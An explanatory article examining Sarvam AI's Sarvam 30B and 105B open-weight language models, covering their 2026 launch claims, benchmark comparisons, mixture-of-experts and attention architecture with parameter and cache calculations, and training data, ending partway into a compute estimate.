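# Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B: India's Open Language Models and the Evidence on How Good They Are

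## What Sarvam launched and what it claimed

Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B are large language models from Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru. The company trained them in India with particular attention to Indian languages, unveiled them in New Delhi on 18 February 2026 and released them for download on 6 March. It claimed that the smaller model was competitive with models of similar size from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, and that the larger one matched other models of about 100 billion parameters and some older, larger models.

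A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the numbers it uses to make these predictions, and training adjusts them over trillions of tokens of text to improve the predictions. Sarvam 30B has about 30 billion parameters and Sarvam 105B has about 105 billion. Both are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks, so they use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. Both Sarvam models are also reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. This tends to help with mathematics and code, but it makes answers longer and slower. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

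### From the summit to the download

The India AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026. *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Rai, 2026) puts attendance at about 300,000, with delegations from more than 80 countries. The Indian government organised the summit under the IndiaAI Mission, which also supplied the computing power for Sarvam's training. Several startups from the programme showed new models during the summit.

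Sarvam announced both models on Wednesday 18 February. IANS's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B models, claims edge over global rivals* reports that the 30B model has a context window of 32,000 tokens and 1 billion active parameters, meaning those used for any single token. The 105B model has a context window of 128,000 tokens and 9 billion active parameters. Padmanabhan (2026), in *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models*, describes a demonstration of Vikram, a chatbot named after the physicist Vikram Sarabhai, which conversed in Hindi, Punjabi and other languages on a basic phone with a physical keypad. Sarvam promised to release both models as open source but did not release the weights that day.

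Sarvam released the weights, or trained parameters, sixteen days later. Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026) dates the rollout to 6 March, and API Evangelist's entry for *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* (2026) gives the same date for the company's own post. Anyone can download the files from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, or from AIKosh, an Indian government repository. Sarvam also offers both models through its API, which other software can call, and the larger one through its chat app, Indus. The Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification. Sarvam calls the models open source, but CiOL's *Sarvam launches open-weight AI models built for multilingual India* uses the more exact term "open-weight". The company published the parameters and sample code for running them, but not the training text.

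The smaller model's specifications had changed by then. Sarvam AI's release post, *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, gives Sarvam 30B 2.4 billion active parameters, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests language models, lists a context window of 65,000 tokens. Articles from launch week still carry the older figures. Sarvam has since changed the larger model too. *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model, Claims Gemini Flash-Lite Performance* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company announced revised weights on 22 November 2026 under the name Sarvam-105B-1711. Without that suffix, "Sarvam 105B" means the March version.

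### The company and its earlier models

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam in August 2023, according to Sarvam AI, though IANS gives the month as July. Raghavan had worked on India's digital public infrastructure. Kumar, the chief executive, had done research at IBM and Microsoft and taught at the engineering institute IIT Madras, according to Business Today's *Meet the minds behind Sarvam AI* (2026). He had also co-founded AI4Bharat, a research initiative that builds open-source AI for Indian languages. The company's name is Sanskrit for "all". Sarvam raised $41 million in its first year, and in June 2026, four months after the launch, it raised another $234 million at a $1.5 billion valuation, as CNA reported in *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026).

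In August 2024 Sarvam released an early version of its first language model, a small one with 2 billion parameters. It released the finished model, Sarvam-1, later that year. Sarvam-1 covers English and ten Indian languages, and Sarvam trained it from scratch, starting with random parameters.

The next model, Sarvam-M, was instead a modified version of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral AI. NVIDIA's *sarvam-m* (2025) dates it to 23 May 2025, and Sarvam AI explains in *Sarvam-M* that the M stands for Mistral. Sarvam fine-tuned the model on selected questions and answers, about a third of them in Indian languages, and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. Users can switch on a "think" mode, in which the model reasons in English before it replies in the user's language. Two weeks later, Sarvam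 released Sarvam-Translate, a translation model for 22 Indian languages built on Google's Gemma 3.

In mid-2025, Sarvam's strongest language models were built on French and American models, which helps explain the emphasis on "from scratch" at the summit. "Everything that Sarvam has built is from scratch, with no data dependency," Kumar said there, according to Padmanabhan's report. Taken literally, that is false of Sarvam-M and Sarvam-Translate, but it makes sense as a remark about the two new models, which Sarvam says it trained itself at every stage. The company has since withdrawn Sarvam-M from its API and directs users to Sarvam 105B.

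### Why Indian languages are hard for most models

The Eighth Schedule of the Indian constitution lists 22 languages, written in 12 scripts by Sarvam's count. Most models learn mainly from English text. *The open-source edge in AI*, an article in IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra, puts the English share of open-source training datasets at about 57%. A model that has seen little Odia or Santali has had little chance to learn the grammar of those languages, and even less to learn a subject such as chemistry in them.

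Tokenization adds a second handicap. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, keeping common strings whole and breaking rare ones into fragments, so one fitted mainly to English will break a Tamil word into many pieces. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam 1* reports that existing multilingual models often needed 4 to 8 tokens per word in Indian scripts, against 1.4 in English. At those rates, a window of 32,000 tokens holds nearly 23,000 English words but only 4,000 to 8,000 words in an Indian language, and each reply takes several times as many steps to generate.

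In 2024, Sarvam translated MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, into ten Indian languages and used it to test Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model's score fell from 61% in English to an average of 38% in the Indian languages. Random guessing would score 25%. Sarvam-1, a quarter of the size, fell only from 48% to 44%. Sarvam did the translations and ran the tests itself. Poor translation may account for some of the drop, but it would have hurt both models.

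A model's accuracy can depend on script as well as language. Many Indians type messages in their own languages using Latin letters, often mixing in English words. Sarvam tested Mistral Small on the same school arithmetic problems, from a set called GSM-8K, in each form. It scored 92% in English, 82% in Indian languages in their usual scripts and 44% in romanized text. Sarvam-M, the model Sarvam made by training Mistral Small further, scored 94%, 92% and 82%. This is probably the best argument for the company's approach in its early work, since the extra training recovered most of the loss and slightly raised the English score.

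Foreign developers also support some of these languages. Google's *Gemma-fied! Putting the power of our most capable family of open models* (2025) lists more than 140 supported languages for Gemma 3, but only six of them are Indian. A lead over a rival model in Santali may therefore be less meaningful than a lead in Hindi, because the rival's developers may hardly have tried to support Santali.

### What the claim was

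At the launch, Sarvam compared Sarvam 30B on mathematics and coding with Gemma 27B, Mistral 24B, OLMo 32B, Nemotron 30B, Qwen-30B and GPT-OSS-20B, according to the Outlook Business article *Sarvam, Gnani.AI Launches Advanced AI Models at the IndiaAI Summit*. The company's March release post gives fuller version names and adds GLM 4.7 Flash to the comparison.

Three of these models are the usual points of reference. Gemma is Google's family of open models, and Sarvam's label, "Gemma 27B It", almost certainly means Gemma 3, from March 2025. Qwen3-30B-Thinking-2507, from the Chinese company Alibaba, dates from July 2025 (the "2507" in its name). OpenAI released GPT-OSS-20B in August 2025. All three were between six and eleven months old when Sarvam presented its models. OLMo 3.1, from the Allen Institute for AI, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano are also on the list and are newer, both from December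 2025, but they got less attention.

Unlike Qwen's and OpenAI's models, Gemma is not a reasoning model, so it does not work through a problem before answering. Sarvam notes under its table that it included Gemma and Mistral only "for completeness" and left their cells blank for the reasoning tests and for the agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Qwen's and OpenAI's models are the fairer comparison, and a win over Gemma 27B in mathematics is weaker evidence than a win over them.

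The wording of the claim varied by source. ETV Bharat reported in *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026) that Sarvam 30B performed "competitively" against GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 27B. Padmanabhan writes that the company's results showed it outperforming several well-known systems. In March, Sarvam itself called its models "globally competitive for their class", which doesn't claim that they beat every rival. On the seven general tests in Sarvam's table, Sarvam 30B beats Gemma on six and trails Qwen on six, so both descriptions are accurate, depending on which rival is meant.

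Sarvam made two comparisons for the 105B model. The first was against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, and GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Sarvam writes that its model "matches or outperforms most open and closed-source frontier models of its class". All three rivals have open weights, so the table doesn't support the claim about closed-source models.

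Sarvam's other comparison, which includes the closed models, is with systems it describes as older and substantially larger: DeepSeek R1 in its May 2025 version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Only DeepSeek has published its model's size, which Kumar gave as 600 billion parameters, so "larger" is a guess for the other three, though a reasonable one. Sarvam's claims were also more modest in March than in February. At the February summit, IANS reports, Kumar said that Sarvam 105B outperforms R1 on several benchmarks, and that it is cheaper than Gemini Flash and better on many benchmarks. The March release post calls it "competitive" with the group.

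The government's India Science, Technology and Innovation Portal misreports some of these comparisons. In *Sarvam AI Unveils Indigenous Multilingual Foundation Models at India AI Impact Summit*, it credits the larger model with competitive results against Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, but Sarvam's tables compare Gemma and Mistral only with the smaller model. A reader of the portal would think Sarvam had shown the 105B to be competitive with models a quarter of its size.

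Sarvam's boldest claim is that both models achieve state-of-the-art results in Indian languages, ahead of models "significantly larger in size". On the download page for *sarvam-105b-fp8*, a compressed version of the larger model, Sarvam AI makes a narrower claim of state-of-the-art performance in 22 Indian languages "for its model size". A larger model that performed better in Tamil would disprove the first claim but not the second.

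### Who produced the evidence

Most of the evidence comes from Sarvam, including the accounts of how it designed and trained the models. The design is easier to check than the training, because anyone with the weights can count the parameters and read the configuration. The training data and training runs are known only from Sarvam's account. Sarvam also measured the models' speed on data-centre chips and on a laptop, using a Qwen3 model as the baseline for Sarvam 30B.

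The benchmark tables also come from Sarvam. It designed the main test in Indian languages and used another company's language model as the judge, and it has published the questions, so others can repeat the test. In one small exercise, an outside site did the grading. Sarvam's staff submitted the models' programs by hand to Codeforces, which runs programming contests and graded them like anyone else's. The contest took place in February 2026, and Sarvam puts the models' knowledge cutoff at June 2025, so the problems are unlikely to have been in their training data.

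Independent testing began after Sarvam released the weights, and by 2 April 2026 Artificial Analysis had run both models on its own benchmarks. It found a large improvement over Sarvam-M, but also weaknesses that Sarvam's tables did not show, including a high rate of made-up answers to factual questions.

There is less evidence from use. Sarvam reports that the 30B model runs Samvaad, its platform for automated phone and chat agents, and that the 105B runs Indus, but Sarvam sells both products. Developers who tried the downloaded models had a more mixed experience, and Open Source For You's *Sarvam AI Launches Open Source Models But Developer Adoption Faces Friction* (2026) reports gaps in tooling and deployment. The Indian government has published figures on the money and computing power it gave the company. Its fact sheet, the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India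 AI Revolution* (2026), came out on 21 February, three days after the launch. It praises Sarvam at length and names its speech and document models, but does not mention Sarvam 30B or Sarvam 105B.

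## How the two models are built

Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B are transformers, the design used in nearly all large language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers (4,096 in both Sarvam models) and passes that list through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token by itself. After the last layer, the model scores all 262,144 tokens in its vocabulary as candidates for the next token.

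Sarvam 30B has 19 layers and Sarvam 105B has 32, according to NVIDIA, whose engineers helped Sarvam build the models and tune them for NVIDIA chips. In both models the first layer has an ordinary feed-forward network, and the remaining layers, 18 in the smaller model and 31 in the larger, have experts instead. A configuration file for Sarvam 30B, published with an 8-bit copy of the weights on Hugging Face, also lists 19 layers, one of them ordinary.

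### One token through an expert layer

An expert is a small feed-forward network with three matrices. Two of them each reduce the token's 4,096 numbers to a list of 1,024 in the 30B or 2,048 in the 105B. The expert passes one of these lists through a function that damps negative values, multiplies the two lists number by number, and uses the third matrix to expand the result back to 4,096 numbers.

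Each expert layer has 128 of these networks and a router that chooses among them. The router holds 4,096 weights for each expert. It multiplies them by the token's 4,096 numbers and adds up the products, which gives a raw score z for that expert. A function known as the sigmoid then squeezes the raw score into the range from 0 to 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The six experts with the highest scores process the token in Sarvam 30B, and the top eight do so in Sarvam 105B. (A small correction to the scores, described below, can change who makes the cut.) One further expert, the shared expert, processes every token whatever the router chooses. The layer then has to combine the results. It divides each chosen expert's score by the sum of the chosen scores, so that the weights g add up to 1, and multiplies the weighted sum by a fixed factor of 2.5. For a token x in the smaller model:

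output = shared(x) + 2.5 × (g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₆E₆(x))

Finally, the layer adds this output to the token's existing numbers, so each layer adjusts the token's representation rather than replacing it.

The router chooses experts afresh for every token at every layer. There are about 5.4 billion ways to pick 6 experts from 128, and 1.4 trillion ways to pick 8, so two tokens rarely need to use the same set. Any specialisation among the experts comes from training; nobody assigns a subject such as Tamil or algebra to a particular one. NVIDIA writes that the shared expert handles common features while the others take on specialised tasks. That is the purpose of the design, but neither NVIDIA nor Sarvam has published an analysis of what the experts in these models learned.

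Routing also takes time. When NVIDIA first measured Sarvam 30B, choosing the experts took about half as long as running them. Engineers then rewrote the code to make routing faster. The shared expert doesn't depend on the router's choice, so the chip can run it while the router is still working.

### Keeping 128 experts busy

Without correction, a router tends to send too many tokens to some experts. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router sends it still more. In the worst case, known as routing collapse, the router sends all tokens to a few experts and the other experts' parameters go unused. An uneven load also wastes hardware, because developers spread the experts over many chips, and the chips with less-used experts sit idle while the others finish.

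The older remedy adds a penalty for uneven loads to the quantity that training minimises. This works, but a strong penalty can push tokens towards experts that are less suited to them, and a weak one may not balance the load.

Sarvam instead gives each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts but ignores when weighting their outputs. Suppose experts A and B are competing for the last place, with scores of 0.70 and 0.65 for some token. If A has had too many tokens lately, its bias might be −0.05, while B's might be +0.05. B then wins by 0.70 to 0.65, but the layer still uses B's original 0.65 to compute its weight. Sarvam has not given its rule for updating the biases. The version published by the Chinese company DeepSeek lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by a small fixed amount after each training step and raises it for every underloaded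 one. The method adds no penalty to the training objective, which is why Sarvam calls it "auxiliary-loss-free router balancing" on its download pages.

The sigmoid matters for the same reason. Many earlier models used softmax, which makes the experts' scores add up to 1, so raising one expert's score lowers the others. With the sigmoid, each expert's score depends only on its own raw score. Sarvam AI reports that this improved load balance among the experts and reduced collapse during training. The explanation is plausible and fits what other developers have chosen, but the company's release post includes no load statistics or comparison run to support it.

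### Counting the parameters

The models' names give their approximate parameter counts, and almost all of those parameters are in the experts. In Sarvam 105B, each expert has three matrices of 4,096 × 2,048 parameters, or about 25.2 million parameters in total. With 128 experts in each of the 31 expert layers, the experts have 99.9 billion parameters. The rest of the model has about 6 billion.

A single token uses far fewer parameters than the full model contains. It passes through 8 chosen experts and 1 shared expert in each of the 31 expert layers, for a total of 279 experts and 7.0 billion parameters. The ordinary first layer adds 0.2 billion, and attention adds about 3.0 billion. This brings the total to 10.27 billion, in line with the 10.3 billion listed on Sarvam AI's download page for the model.

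The attention figure assumes 64 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation). The download page gives the heads' widths but not their number, so the count comes from ApX's *Sarvam-105B*, an entry in a catalogue of model specifications. The sum supports that count, since half as many heads would bring the active parameters to 8.8 billion and twice as many to 13.2 billion. The figure also assumes that Sarvam splits its compressed attention data as DeepSeek does but leaves out DeepSeek's separate compression of the queries.

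The same method works for Sarvam 30B. Its experts are half as wide, at 12.6 million parameters each, and the configuration file gives all the other dimensions. This table shows the results for both models, in billions of parameters.

| Part of the model | 30B, stored | 30B, per token | 105B, stored | 105B, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts the router chooses from | 28.99 | 1.36 | 99.86 | 6.24 |
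| Shared experts | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Ordinary first feed-forward network | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.68 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Routers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Subtotal | 30.0 | 2.37 | 103.9 | 10.27 |
| Vocabulary tables | 2.15 | not counted | 2.15 | not counted |
| Total | 32.2 | 2.37 | 106.0 | 10.27 |

The vocabulary tables, or embeddings, convert tokens to numbers at the model's input and numbers to token scores at its output. Each has 262,144 × 4,096 entries, or 1.07 billion. The configuration file shows that Sarvam 30B keeps two separate tables, and the 105B column is calculated on the assumption that Sarvam 105B does too.

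The file size of Sarvam 30B provides an independent check on its parameter count. The Indian government's AIKosh repository lists Sarvam AI's *sarvam-30B* (2026) at 59.92 GB. Assuming two bytes per parameter and 2³⁰ bytes per gigabyte, that is 32.2 billion parameters, so the model's name fits only if the vocabulary tables are left out. ApX lists a total of 106 billion parameters for the larger model.

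All of a model's parameters have to be in memory, because the router may send the next token to any expert. At two bytes per parameter, Sarvam 105B takes up about 212 GB, more than two 80 GB NVIDIA H100 chips can hold. Sarvam's 8-bit version halves that, and the company's sample commands run it on two chips. The active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token takes and, when the chip serves a single user, how much data it must read per token. In these respects the 105B is closer to an ordinary 10-billion-parameter model.

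### Attention and the KV cache

A model's memory needs also grow with the length of the conversation, and here the two models differ in design as well as size.

In attention, each head computes three short lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the head compares its query with the keys of all the tokens so far. Tokens whose keys match well get larger weights, and the head multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. In "The tea was too hot, so she let it cool", some head may link "it" to "tea" this way. The keys and values of past tokens never change, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token.

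In the original transformer design, every head has its own keys and values, so the cache becomes very large. Sarvam 30B shrinks the cache with grouped-query attention (GQA). The model has 64 query heads but only 4 sets of keys and values, so 16 heads share each set. Those heads can still attend to different tokens because their queries differ. Each key and each value has 64 numbers, so a layer stores 4 × 64 × 2, or 512, numbers per token. Over 19 layers, at two bytes per number, that is 19,456 bytes per token.

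Sarvam 105B uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Each attention layer compresses the 4,096 numbers representing a token into a much shorter list and stores only that list. When processing later tokens, the layer can multiply the list by fixed matrices to rebuild separate keys and values for all 64 heads. In practice, the software can merge those matrices with others in the calculation and skip the rebuilding.

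Like most current models, Sarvam 105B marks a token's position by rotating parts of its queries and keys, which interferes with the merging. DeepSeek's solution is to keep a small positional part of the key outside the compression and share it across all heads. In DeepSeek's models, the compressed list has 512 numbers and the positional part has 64, for a total of 576. Sarvam's download page also gives 576, but describes it as a large "head_dim" that increases the capacity of each head. It makes more sense as the count of numbers the model stores per token in each layer. At 32 layers and two bytes per number, that comes to 36,864 bytes per token, or 36 KiB (units of 1,024 bytes). The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists the same figure in his *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of open-weight designs. He lists 19 KiB for the smaller model, which matches the calculation above.

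| | Sarvam 30B | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored per token and layer | 512 | 576 |
| Layers | 19 | 32 |
| Cache per token | 19.5 KB | 36.9 KB |
| Cache for 131,072 tokens (128K) | 2.6 GB | 4.8 GB |
| The same with separate, uncompressed keys and values | 40.8 GB | 171.8 GB |

The last row shows how much memory these methods save. Without compression, Sarvam 105B would store a key of 192 numbers and a value of 128 for each of its 64 heads, or 20,480 numbers per layer. The cache for one full-length conversation would then fill the memory of more than two H100 chips, not counting the model itself. MLA makes the cache about 36 times smaller, and GQA makes the 30B's cache 16 times smaller. Sarvam's sample command for the 105B also stores the cache at one byte per number, which halves the 4.8 GB to 2.4 GB.

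The 105B, which uses MLA, stores slightly more per layer than the 30B, 576 numbers against 512, although Sarvam writes that MLA "further reduces memory requirements" compared with the smaller model's design. The 30B's form of GQA already uses little memory because it stores only four sets of short keys and values. MLA may offer better quality for a similar amount of memory. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, describes it as more complicated to implement but potentially better in modelling performance, based on DeepSeek's 2024 experiments, the most recent like-for-like comparison he knows of. Sarvam has not published a comparison of the two designs at the same size.

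Both caches are small by current standards, though not the smallest. IBM's Granite 4.1, a conventional 30-billion-parameter model with GQA and 64 layers, needs 256 KiB per token according to Raschka's gallery, over 13 times as much as Sarvam 30B. Mistral's 119-billion-parameter model of March 2026 uses MLA, as Sarvam 105B does, but needs much less memory, at 22.5 KiB. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, one of the rivals in Sarvam's tables, needs only 6 KiB because just 6 of its 52 layers use attention. Sarvam kept full attention in every layer and saved memory in the smaller model by using few layers.

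### Where the published figures disagree

The models' dimensions support the active-parameter counts that Sarvam published with the weights, 2.4 billion for Sarvam 30B and 10.3 billion for Sarvam 105B, rather than the launch figures of 1 billion and 9 billion. Sarvam AI's download page describes the 2.4 billion as "non-embedding" active parameters, so that count excludes the vocabulary tables. The 10.3 billion figure has no such label, but it also matches the model's dimensions only if the tables are excluded.

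It's hard to find a rule that produces both launch figures. Counting only the experts that the router chooses gives 1.36 billion for the 30B, which someone might have rounded to 1 billion, but it gives 6.2 billion for the 105B, not 9 billion. Sarvam has not explained the change. It may have given rough numbers at launch or described earlier configurations.

NVIDIA's *Sarvam*, a documentation page for its training software, gives a third figure for the smaller model, 3 billion active parameters, which has a more likely explanation. The model uses its whole output table for every token it generates, because it has to score every entry in the vocabulary, and including that table raises the count from 2.4 to 3.4 billion. NVIDIA may have included it, or rounded up. Whether the vocabulary tables are counted matters when comparing models of this size, because tables for 262,144 tokens are large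 relative to a small active model. Leaving them out makes a rival with a smaller vocabulary look relatively worse.

For the context window of Sarvam 30B there are three numbers:

- 32,000 tokens, the launch figure, which the government's India Science, Technology and Innovation Portal also gives
- 64K, or 65,536, which is the limit for Sarvam's own service in Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-30B (Deprecated)* and which Artificial Analysis rounds to 65,000
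- 131,072, which is the highest position the configuration file allows and the figure in Raschka's gallery

The two larger figures are compatible, because a configuration file sets how many positions the software will accept, and a model can accept a long text without making good use of all of it. Sarvam ran its benchmarks for the 30B with a maximum of 65,536 tokens, so its published results offer no evidence about longer contexts. Memory was probably not the reason for the lower limit, since the cache for the full 131,072 tokens takes only 2.6 GB. Sarvam has published nothing that settles why the launch figure was 32,000. That figure might date from before the end of the final pre-training phase, which extended the context, or it might have been a limit of the service at the time.

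The stated context length of Sarvam 105B has been 128K tokens since launch, and Sarvam AI's API documentation, *Sarvam-105B*, gives the same figure. Both models encode position as rotations at many speeds, like the hands of a clock. Sarvam 30B uses unusually slow rotations from the start, so that even distant positions remain distinct. Sarvam 105B starts with the standard speeds and then slows them by a factor of up to 40, using a published method called YaRN.

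Catalogues of model specifications introduce errors. ApX lists the width of the 105B's ordinary first layer as 2,048, but Sarvam's page lists it as 16,384. ApX also gives a cache size of 4.5 GB for a context of 8,000 tokens, which is actually the size for the full 128K context. At 8,000 tokens, the cache takes about 0.3 GB.

These calculations describe the March versions. In its notice about the revised Sarvam-105B-1711, Sarvam AI mentions no change other than new weights, so the calculations should apply to that version too.

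### What came from earlier designs

Neither model's architecture contains much that is new. The 105B follows DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek published in December 2024 and later used as the basis of its reasoning model R1. Raschka (2025) highlights two techniques that made V3 efficient and distinguished it from many other models: multi-head latent attention (MLA) and mixture of experts. Sarvam 105B uses both, with many of the same settings. Sarvam 105B and DeepSeek-V3 both store 576 numbers per token in each layer, use head widths of 192 and 128, and have experts 2,048 numbers wide. Both send each token to eight chosen experts and a shared one, score experts with a sigmoid, balance them with a bias, multiply the chosen experts' output by 2.5, and stretch their positions by a factor of 40. NVIDIA explicitly compares Sarvam 105B with DeepSeek-V3. The architecture section of Sarvam's release post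 explains the same components without naming DeepSeek.

Sarvam 30B resembles a different family, Ling 2.0 from the Chinese developer inclusionAI. NVIDIA's documentation page *nemo_automodel.components.models.ling_v2.model* says Ling 2.0 combines GQA, ordinary feed-forward layers at the start, sigmoid routing, shared experts and a balancing bias. Both Ling and Sarvam 30B also normalise queries and keys, a common way to keep training stable. The two are close enough that software for one can run the other. Hugging Face's *Sarvam-30B*, a user's heavily compressed build of the Indian model, lists its architecture as "bailingmoe2", the label for Ling 2.0 in a popular program for running models on personal computers.

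That label identifies the sequence of calculations a model performs, so it doesn't contradict Sarvam's account of building its models from scratch. Two models can perform the same calculations with entirely different weights, and an architecture diagram doesn't show whether those weights were inherited or trained anew. Raschka's gallery includes a German-English model from July 2026 that uses the Nemotron 3 Nano architecture without modification, but its developers trained it from scratch on 26.7 trillion tokens. Other models in the gallery did inherit their weights, such as one that adds a small set of extra parameters to Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Sarvam-M also inherited its weights, from Mistral.

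The models' dimensions are better evidence, because a developer who fine-tunes an existing model normally keeps its matrices at their original sizes. Sarvam 105B represents each token with 4,096 numbers and has 32 layers and 128 experts per layer, while DeepSeek-V3 uses 7,168 numbers, 61 layers and 256 experts per layer. Sarvam 105B therefore can't be a fine-tuned copy of V3 or R1. The dimensions don't rule out that Sarvam cut down a larger model and retrained what remained, as NVIDIA did to make one of its small Nemotron models from a version more than twice the size. Testing for that would require comparing Sarvam 105B's weights with those of a suspected parent, which anyone who downloads both models can do.

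So far, the direct evidence that the weights are Sarvam's own consists of statements by Sarvam and NVIDIA, which writes that the models "were pretrained from scratch" with its software. NVIDIA's engineers took part, so the company was in a position to know, but it also sells the chips and uses the project to promote them. The mismatch in dimensions is consistent with the two companies' account, and nothing in the published specifications contradicts it.

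Borrowing a design is also common. Mistral, Moonshot and Z.ai have all released models with MLA. Raschka reviewed ten open-weight architectures from the first two months of 2026 and concluded that many designs work well and that differences in performance probably come from data quality and the training recipe.

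## How the models were trained

Sarvam trained both models in three stages. Pre-training adjusted each model's initially random parameters until it could predict text, supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for succeeding at tasks. The fullest account of this training is a few paragraphs in Sarvam AI's release post, which describes the March versions. Sarvam AI's changelog records the November switch to Sarvam-105B-1711, but not how the company trained the new weights.

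### Pre-training

Sarvam pre-trained the 30B on 16 trillion tokens and the 105B on 12 trillion. The text included code, general web pages, specialised knowledge collections, mathematics and multilingual material. Sarvam chose the proportions after several ablations, which are trial runs that change or remove one component to measure its effect. It says the final mixture emphasised reasoning, factual grounding and software.

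Sarvam trained the models in a long main phase, a mid-training phase, and a phase that extended them to longer contexts. It has said little about these phases beyond their names, but Gnani, a competing Indian startup, has described a similar sequence. Gnani started from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano instead of random parameters. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) report in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* that Gnani trained it first on broad English and Indian-language data, then on high-quality data, and also directly on sequences of 131,072 tokens. Sarvam has not given the sequence length for its own last phase, which would help settle how much of the 131,072-token limit in Sarvam 30B's configuration file the model can really use.

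Sarvam also reports that the 105B overtook the 30B on benchmarks "remarkably early in training", and takes this as a sign of efficient scaling. It gives no learning curves, so the claim is hard to evaluate. The larger model does over four times as much arithmetic per token, and after about 3.7 trillion tokens it had used as much computing as the 30B's entire training run. It made better use of each operation only if it overtook the finished 30B before that point.

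### Indian languages and synthetic text

Sarvam says it devoted "a substantial portion of the training budget" to the ten most spoken Indian languages, but it gives no percentage and does not say how much went to the other twelve scheduled languages. Those twelve probably received some training, since Puri writes in *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA* that Sarvam trained its models for 22 Indian languages. But Sarvam's API documentation lists only the top ten and English as supported, which suggests that the other twelve received much less training.

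Even the largest Indian languages have little text online. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) compares a public web collection of over 14 trillion English words with one of 11.17 billion Hindi words. At two tokens per word, the Hindi collection would make up 0.14% of Sarvam 30B's training data. A developer who wants a substantial share of Indian-language text has to find other sources, repeat the same text many times, or generate more.

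Sarvam says it invested heavily in synthetic data for every category of text, but it doesn't describe how it generated the data. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat describe how they generated their own synthetic corpus. For the twelve languages with the most resources, they used Google's Gemma 4 to translate English documents, grade the translations and rewrite those that failed. Software then converted some of the results to Latin letters. They used separate methods for the other ten languages and produced about 2.83 trillion tokens in total. In experiments on twelve languages, models trained on this corpus combined with natural text did better on knowledge and reasoning than models trained on a baseline of public corpora.

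The general approach can work, but it depends on quality control. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat warn that generated text can change the meaning of the original, repeat itself or sound unnatural, and that romanized versions can have inconsistent spelling. Sarvam has not said whether it used its own translation model, Sarvam-Translate, to produce its synthetic text.

The closest available figure for the amount of Indian-language text is for an earlier model, Sarvam-1. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat list 2 trillion tokens in ten Indian languages for that model and mark the data as closed. If Sarvam reused all of that text once, it would make up roughly an eighth of the 30B's training data, allowing for some difference in how the two models split words. The true share could be much higher or lower.

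### Outside data and tools

Sarvam used some external datasets, although Kumar said at the launch that it had built everything with "no data dependency". Padmanabhan took this to mean that the company had not relied on external datasets, and on that reading the claim is wrong. Puri, who works for NVIDIA, wrote the same week that Sarvam was using some of NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets, and NVIDIA's customer case study, *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People*, also lists them. Sarvam's own release post says that the company took fine-tuning prompts from open datasets.

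NVIDIA and Sarvam have not said which Nemotron datasets Sarvam used, or at which stage. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its 30-billion-parameter model, lists filtered code from GitHub, synthetic code, synthetic material on science and reasoning, and separate collections for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Such data would help more with mathematics and programming than with Tamil. If Sarvam used it, Sarvam 30B and Nemotron 3 Nano, which Sarvam presents as rivals, would have been trained partly on the same text.

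Another source, according to the case study, was "noisy Hinglish scraped from the web". Hinglish mixes Hindi and English, so it could help the models handle informal messages. Cleaning this text was slow, and at times the expensive chips sat partly idle while ordinary processors prepared the data.

Sarvam writes that it developed and ran every stage in-house, including the infrastructure for reinforcement learning. Puri names NVIDIA software at every stage: NeMo Curator for preparing data, the NeMo framework and Megatron-LM for pre-training, and NeMo RL for the later training. The two accounts are compatible if Sarvam built its own system on NVIDIA's libraries, and Sarvam thanks NVIDIA for libraries in its post. Most developers use other people's training software, so this takes little away from Sarvam's work, though it makes "in-house" a looser description than it sounds.

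### How much computing the training took

Sarvam has not published the amount of computing it used, but a standard rule gives an estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

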